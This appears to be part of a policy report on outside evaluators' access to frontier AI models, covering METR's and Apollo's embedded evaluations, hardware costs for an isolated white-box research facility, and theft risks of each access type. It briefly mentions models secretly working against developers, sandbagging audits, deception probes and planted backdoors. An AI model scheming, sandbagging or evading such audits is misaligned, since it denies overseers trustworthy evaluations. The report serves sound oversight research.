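Evaluators may also avoid work that could cost them their access. METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped judgement calls in how they wrote and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings. But the same worry could affect which experiments a team proposes, and readers would have no way to see that.

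Anthropic's main reply is that it can't veto METR's publications. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but does accept free access and tokens. These arrangements protect against a developer burying a bad result, but they don't give METR a right to run a particular experiment.

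They also don't ensure that anybody else can check the work. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the report harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Anthropic would probably make similar redactions to a white-box result, since a full account of a probe includes the layer it reads and the length of its vector. METR might be allowed to report that a probe had detected deception, but not to publish enough for another team to repeat the test. A second embedded team could repeat it privately if Anthropic let one in.

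Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. That would leave little time for experiments. The sandbagging audit alone, which was mostly unsuccessful, took the equivalent of six people working full-time for a week.

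### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has been more specific about technical access. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of embedded evaluations. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

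Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will test whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether strong evaluations can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first question, OpenAI has promised selected checkpoints and training data, along with "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". That is a clearer commitment to experiments than any reported for METR at Anthropic, though it leaves open how much compute Apollo will get and whether it can change the weights.

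Goodfire's assignment is explicitly white-box. Its interpretability researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside pilot of white-box access to a closed model, so this may be the first one announced. Using its own platform also makes Goodfire less dependent on OpenAI's tools, although it will still need hardware and probably engineering help from OpenAI. If the platform reads activations in the same way as Goodfire's system for Kimi K2, the researchers will learn the model's width. OpenAI must have either accepted this or found a way to hide the width.

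thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. An employee can follow an unexpected lead into another team's work, while an assessor whose access depends on the needs of one evaluation may have to ask for more. For a planned white-box experiment, though, a narrow agreement that includes checkpoints and compute could be more useful than a broad one that excludes the architecture.

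Apollo's terms also give it a reason to prefer experiments to interviews. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If an engineer says that a training run rewarded deception and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo will need to find evidence in the data or the checkpoints before publishing the claim.

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it may not be able to compare their models' internals. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The developers and evaluators had also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Rules like these protect trade secrets, but they would make it difficult for one team to run the same probe on Claude and GPT models to see whether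 a warning sign in one also appears in the other.

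## What the cases imply for equipping one facility

An embedded team borrows its host's GPUs, software and data, but a separate facility has to buy or import all three. The computers needed to probe and steer a trillion-parameter model would cost about $2 million, and those needed for large-scale retraining would cost about $24 million. Getting each developer's model to run correctly on these computers may be harder than paying for them.

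### Nine cases compared

| Case | Model size | GPUs | Storage | Software | Data | Isolation | What researchers could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | Very little | vLLM with vLLM-Lens | 371 role-playing samples | None | Read and steer the residual stream |
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 80 for six hours | 33 TB | Modified SGLang | 3 billion tokens | None reported | Train an SAE and steer with it |
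| OpenAI, gpt-oss | 0.12 trillion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI's training software, a browser, a terminal | Biology and hacking tasks | Developer's own systems | Retrain the model |
| OLMoTrace | Searches data only | None | 40 TB | infini-gram index | 4.6 trillion training tokens | None | Match answers to training text |
| Newspapers' lawyers at OpenAI | Searched data only | None reported | Undisclosed | Their own programs | OpenAI's training data | Machines run by OpenAI | Search the data |
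| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Undisclosed | 1 | Undisclosed | Google's private code | Secret test questions | Enclave in Google's cloud | Query the model |
| Pour Demain, GLM-5.1 | 0.74 trillion | 8 | Undisclosed | vLLM-Lens | Undisclosed | Enclave | Read and steer activations |
| Los Alamos, o3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed share of 2,560 | Undisclosed | Chat interface | The laboratories' own | Classified network | Query the model |
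| METR at Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anthropic's internal systems | Internal documents and interviews | Developer's offices | Review risks; white-box access undisclosed |

The three teams that studied the internals of very large models all added their tools to an inference server instead of using an ordinary research library, and they used between 8 and 80 GPUs. Where storage needs are known, saved activations or training data took up most of the space, not the weights.

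The cases differ most in who owned the model. All the reported white-box work by outsiders used open weights. Outsiders who worked with closed models could query them, search training data or read documents, but nobody has reported giving outsiders a closed model's activations or gradients at an isolated site. A facility would therefore be combining white-box research by outsiders with access to closed models, which have so far worked only separately.

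### Assumptions behind the sizing

The estimates below use NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current node with eight GPUs, and rest on these assumptions:

- **Memory:** 2.1 TB per node, the figure on NVIDIA's product page. The user guide from NVIDIA says 2.3 TB.
- **Power:** 14.5 kW per node, from the same guide, plus 30% for cooling, storage and networking. The 30% is a guess.
- **Price:** $547,000 per node. HigherGov's *NNG15SD72B-1333ND26FNB770200* (2026) records an August order by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for four servers with the same type of GPU, worth up to $2,189,867.
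- **Networking and installation:** 15% of the price of the nodes. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from an investor's newsletter, estimates about 14% for a larger system.
- **Storage:** $500 per terabyte, which is also a guess.
- **Coding agent:** one node for an open-weight model that writes code and scores answers.

The node price agrees well with other evidence. Nine nodes would have 72 GPUs and cost $4.9 million. Data Gravity examined purchase orders for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a single rack with 72 GPUs of the same generation, and found a price of just under $5.0 million. Other reports give higher prices for that rack, such as the $6 million to $6.5 million in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

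The storage price is less certain because memory chips have become much more expensive. According to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*, Morgan Stanley estimates that the memory in NVIDIA's next rack costs about $2 million, 435% more than the memory in the current one.

### Three levels for a trillion-parameter model

| | Probing and steering | SAEs and LoRA | Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data attribution |
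|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| GPUs | 24 | 48 | 288 |
| GPU memory | 6.3 TB | 12.6 TB | 76 TB |
| Storage | 100 TB | 500 TB | 3 PB |
| Power | 57 kW | 113 kW | 680 kW |
| Purchase cost | $1.9 million | $4.0 million | $24 million |

**Probing and steering.** The model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits. Two nodes can hold it and leave about another 2 TB for conversations and gradients. If one node fails, an 8-bit copy still fits on the other. The third node runs the coding agent. A single node would be enough for a small team that never needs 16-bit weights. Vultr, a cloud company, loaded the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 at 8 bits on a node of older B200 GPUs and still had room for 691,392 tokens of conversation. Most of the 100 TB of storage is for the local copy of public software packages, and the rest is for helper models and saved activations.

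Many existing server rooms could probably house equipment at this level. Each node needs about as much power as a whole rack of conventional servers, which Data Gravity puts at about 14 kW.

Two more nodes train LoRA adapters while other researchers continue to probe the model. A third trains SAEs and runs the model that labels their features. A collection of activations from four layers, like Goodfire's, takes 132 TB, and the facility should have room for collections from two versions of the model. A node's drives hold only 30.7 TB, slightly less than the activations from one layer, so SAE training also needs fast shared storage.

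**Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data attribution.** Twelve of the 36 nodes train the model. Together they have 25 TB of GPU memory, compared with about 20 TB in the published run that trained Kimi K2 on 256 H100s. Another twelve generate the model's attempts for reinforcement learning. Six let everyone else continue working with probes, SAEs and LoRA, and the last six run attribution and replace failed machines. Supermicro's *SuperCluster B300 2OU Systems* (2025) lists 36 nodes with 288 GPUs as one product.

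Storage at this level consists of:

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Everything from the SAE and LoRA level | 500 TB |
| Training text, a fast index and document vectors | 395 TB |
| Ten training checkpoints | 140 TB |
| Stored gradients for fine-tuning data | 21 TB |
| Activations from every layer, saved once | 2,000 TB |

The figures for training data and gradients are for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A facility that never saves every layer at once would need only about 1.1 PB of storage.

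Even this machine is too small to trace a model's behaviour to texts across its full training corpus. Computing a gradient for every text DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on would occupy all 288 GPUs for most of a year, assuming each is slightly more than twice as fast as an H100.

One GB300 rack might be enough for a facility that needs supervised fine-tuning but can put off reinforcement learning. Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* describes a rack with 20 TB of GPU memory, and full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB plus activations. The fit is tight, but all the GPUs share one fast connection. The school's system draws about 135 kW at peak, needs two more racks of supporting equipment, and pumps its cooling water to the roof.

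Data Gravity estimates that such a rack costs about $5.7 million installed and working, excluding storage and a building. A complete site could cost far more. The Next Web's *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military’s top science school* mentions one unconfirmed estimate of $15 million for the school's system.

None of these totals includes the building, guards, technicians or people to check what leaves the facility. For a public institution, these could easily matter more than the computers. The largest level would take about a quarter of one year's budget at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has £66 million a year.

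The cost of each GPU-hour used also depends on how busy the machines are. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 rack, with its cost spread over five years, comes to $2.56 per GPU-hour used if its GPUs work 90% of the time, $3.84 at 60%, and about $11.50 at 20%. The last figure is more than the $10.50 it reports as a list price for renting a GPU of the previous generation. This is a reason to buy the second level first and add the third only when several teams have experiments ready.

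### A model five times larger

| | Probing and steering | SAEs and LoRA | Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 14 | 144 |
| Storage | 200 TB | 1 PB | 6 PB |
| Power | 130 kW | 260 kW | 2.7 MW |
| Purchase cost | $4.5 million | $9.3 million | $94 million |

A model with 5 trillion parameters takes 10 TB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so each working copy needs six nodes instead of two. The first two levels cost only 2.3 times as much as before, because the larger model fills more of its nodes' memory than the smaller one, which left half free, and because the coding agent's node doesn't change.

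Retraining costs nearly four times as much. Full fine-tuning takes 80 TB of memory before activations, so the estimate includes 60 nodes for training, plus another 60 for generating attempts. Each checkpoint takes 70 TB of storage. The estimate assumes that storage for activations only doubles.

### What a national supercomputer would offer

Britain already has a machine large enough for all of this. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips in 1,362 nodes, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. NVIDIA reports that the government invested £225 million in it, which works out to about £41,000 per chip.

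| | Isambard-AI | 36-node facility |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 5,448 | 288 |
| GPU memory | 523 TB | 76 TB |
| 8-bit performance | 21 exaflops | 2.6 exaflops |
| Storage | About 25 PB | 3 PB |
| Power | Under 5 MW | 0.68 MW |

Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would take at least 167 of the Isambard cluster's chips, about 3% of the machine. A model five times larger would take 15%. *vLLM-lens* reports that the UK institute's developers tuned and timed their tool on Isambard, so the institute has already done the lightest kind of white-box work there.

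Isambard-AI is less convenient for very large models than its size suggests. Each node has 384 GB of fast GPU memory, so a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits needs at least six nodes, where one or two B300 nodes would be enough. Splitting a model across many nodes also adds more communication delay on Isambard-AI, because each node has four network links of 200 gigabits per second, compared with eight links of 800 on a DGX B300.

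Isambard-AI's openness is a larger obstacle. *Isambard-AI* (2024), its design paper, describes a system for people used to cloud computing, who reach it through notebooks and web pages. Even a sealed-off part of the machine, like those FRIDGE uses, might not satisfy the developer of a closed model. For open-weight models, where theft isn't a concern, borrowing time on Isambard-AI makes much more sense than building anything.

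### Different chips and private code

Model weights need code to run them, and that code depends on the chip. Google runs Gemini mainly on its own TPUs, while Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Both companies keep their code private, so a shared facility would need either several kinds of hardware or converted versions of the models.

The same weights can behave differently when different code runs them. Anthropic documented this in a September 2025 post-mortem on faults that had worsened Claude's answers for several weeks. A misconfiguration on TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A second fault came from the TPU compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the chip. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the best token was sometimes missing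 from the choices.

The second fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. In white-box research, attaching a hook could hide or trigger such a fault, and a researcher might then attribute the compiler's effect to the model.

Moonshot AI saw Kimi K2 produce malformed tool calls at different rates depending on which company hosted it, even though the weights were public, so Moonshot published a test for comparing hosts.

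These were mostly bugs that careful engineers can fix. Before shipping a converted model, a developer could record its token probabilities and activations for several thousand prompts on the original chips. The facility would then run the same prompts and compare the results. This should catch a wrong layer or a badly rounded weight, but it could miss a fault that affects one answer in ten thousand. Audits for rare behaviour would be most exposed to such faults.

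Buying the original chips avoids conversion, but a facility might not be able to buy them, because Google and Amazon have mostly rented out their chips through their own clouds. Each type of chip also needs its own compiler, its own version of the research tools, and staff who understand it. Even so, University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes a planned British national supercomputer with several kinds of chips, due in 2030. Of its £750 million budget, £400 million is for specialised chips.

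Conversion may be less of a problem for running a model than for training it. OpenAI's o3 runs on NVIDIA chips at Los Alamos, Google tested Gemini on an H100, and Anthropic already serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs. All three companies therefore have NVIDIA code for at least one of their models, though it would need hooks before it could be used for probing. Full fine-tuning also needs training code, which Google writes for TPUs. An NVIDIA-only facility could probably support probing, steering and SAEs on all three developers' models well before it could support full fine-tuning.

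### Who would maintain the software at an international facility

An international body's staff can't repair code they aren't allowed to read, so each developer would have to maintain its own:

| Developer | What exists already | What the developer would have to add and maintain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The installation of o3 at Los Alamos | A version for ordinary servers with hooks; training code |
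| Google | Offline Gemini for customers' own buildings | Hooks; training code for NVIDIA GPUs, or TPUs to run the existing code |
| Anthropic | NVIDIA code for serving Claude | An offline package with hooks; training code |
| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and other open-weight developers | Support in public inference servers | Usually nothing, because the body's staff could do the work |

The body would maintain what all the models share, such as drivers, storage, the internal network and egress checks. It should also define one interface for reading a layer, adding a vector or computing a gradient. Each developer would write an adapter for it, so researchers could use the same probe code on every model. Without a common interface, ten research teams might each have to learn four private systems.

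A developer has little commercial reason to fix a broken hook quickly, especially if the hook might reveal something embarrassing. The agreement would need to set repair deadlines and name engineers allowed to enter the site. Governments could also interfere. According to the University of Bristol, British firms lost access to a frontier model overnight because of a decision made in another country. A copy already inside an isolated facility would keep running after such a decision, but its owner could stop sending updates or, if the contract allowed, demand the copy back.

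### Which tools raise the risk of theft

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the dangers of different kinds of access to closed models. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts. Google supported the project. In their Access–Risk Matrix, they rate a type of access high if it is a main route for an attack that would otherwise be much harder, and medium if it meaningfully helps an attacker.

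Here are the ratings most relevant to theft, matched with the tools that use each kind of access:

| Access | Tools that need it | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Chat and black-box audits | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | Probes, SAEs and circuit tracing | High | Medium |
| Changing internals | Steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated |
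| Training data | Search and attribution | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Installing new software on the inference server | Medium | Low |

Reading internals is the only type of access rated high for theft risk, but the category includes both activations and weights, which carry very different risks. A researcher who receives only a probe's score learns almost nothing that would help them copy the model. Someone who saves terabytes of activations for an SAE could hide the weights among them, and someone who can open the weight file could copy the weights directly.

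The medium rating for changing internals probably understates the risk of theft. A researcher who runs their own training code must let that code read every weight it updates, so full fine-tuning involves reading internals as well as changing them. Reinforcement learning is riskier still because it creates more copies of the weights. If a facility ranked its tools by risk of theft, reinforcement learning and full fine-tuning would come first, followed by bulk collection of activations, then steering and probing through a fixed interface. Attribution also belongs near the top when researchers run their own code, since it needs gradients as well as training data.

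Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the highest risk overall, partly because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every user. An isolated facility removes most of that danger if staff destroy the altered copy and never send it back to the developer. The main concerns are then theft and the release of dangerous answers.

They also describe how, in 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without a secure facility or adequate restrictions, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. They recommend several protections against theft, including enclaves, environments that block exports, and logs of each session. They make developers responsible for the technical measures, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the procedural and contractual ones. The ratings are only indicative because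 they come mainly from expert judgement and published incidents, not from measurements of how often each attack works.

### Whether an isolated site can keep up

Supporters of an air-gapped site can point out that it needs only software that runs the model under study, which may stay the same for months. Developers have already delivered closed models to offline sites. A developer could supply the model in a container that has passed its comparison tests, and the container could stay unchanged until the next model arrived. Older hardware would still work, because probing and SAE research depend more on having enough memory than on the fastest chips. Six nodes would cover everything short of large-scale retraining.

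Isolation might also make a developer willing to allow more access. A developer that would never return raw activations over the internet might let researchers read them in a room from which they can't remove files. If so, researchers at an isolated site with older tools could answer questions that they couldn't answer through a better-equipped remote service.

However, each new model can make much of the site's software obsolete. Vultr notes that GLM-5, a public model with public code, doesn't load in versions of vLLM before 0.16.0 and also needed an unreleased version of a second library. For a closed model, the developer's own engineers would have to convert it, add hooks, package it and get it through inspection, while their employer wants them to work on the next model. Meanwhile, the developer's internal researchers would have been studying the model since training, using tools built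 for it.

The hardware will also become outdated. The four B300 servers were ordered in August 2026, and NVIDIA already describes their successor, Vera Rubin, as in full production. A facility that replaces its machines every five years will use older chips for most of that time. This could become a serious problem if developers adopt a number format that those chips can't process directly, as happened to earlier chips when NVIDIA introduced 4-bit arithmetic with the B300's generation. The facility would then have to convert the weights to a higher precision, which takes more memory and may change the model's behaviour.

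An isolated site will therefore almost certainly lag behind the developer. A month's delay would ruin a safety test that has to finish before a model's release, but it would hardly matter to a team studying how models represent deception. Developers could shorten the delay by preparing the facility's version alongside the commercial one.
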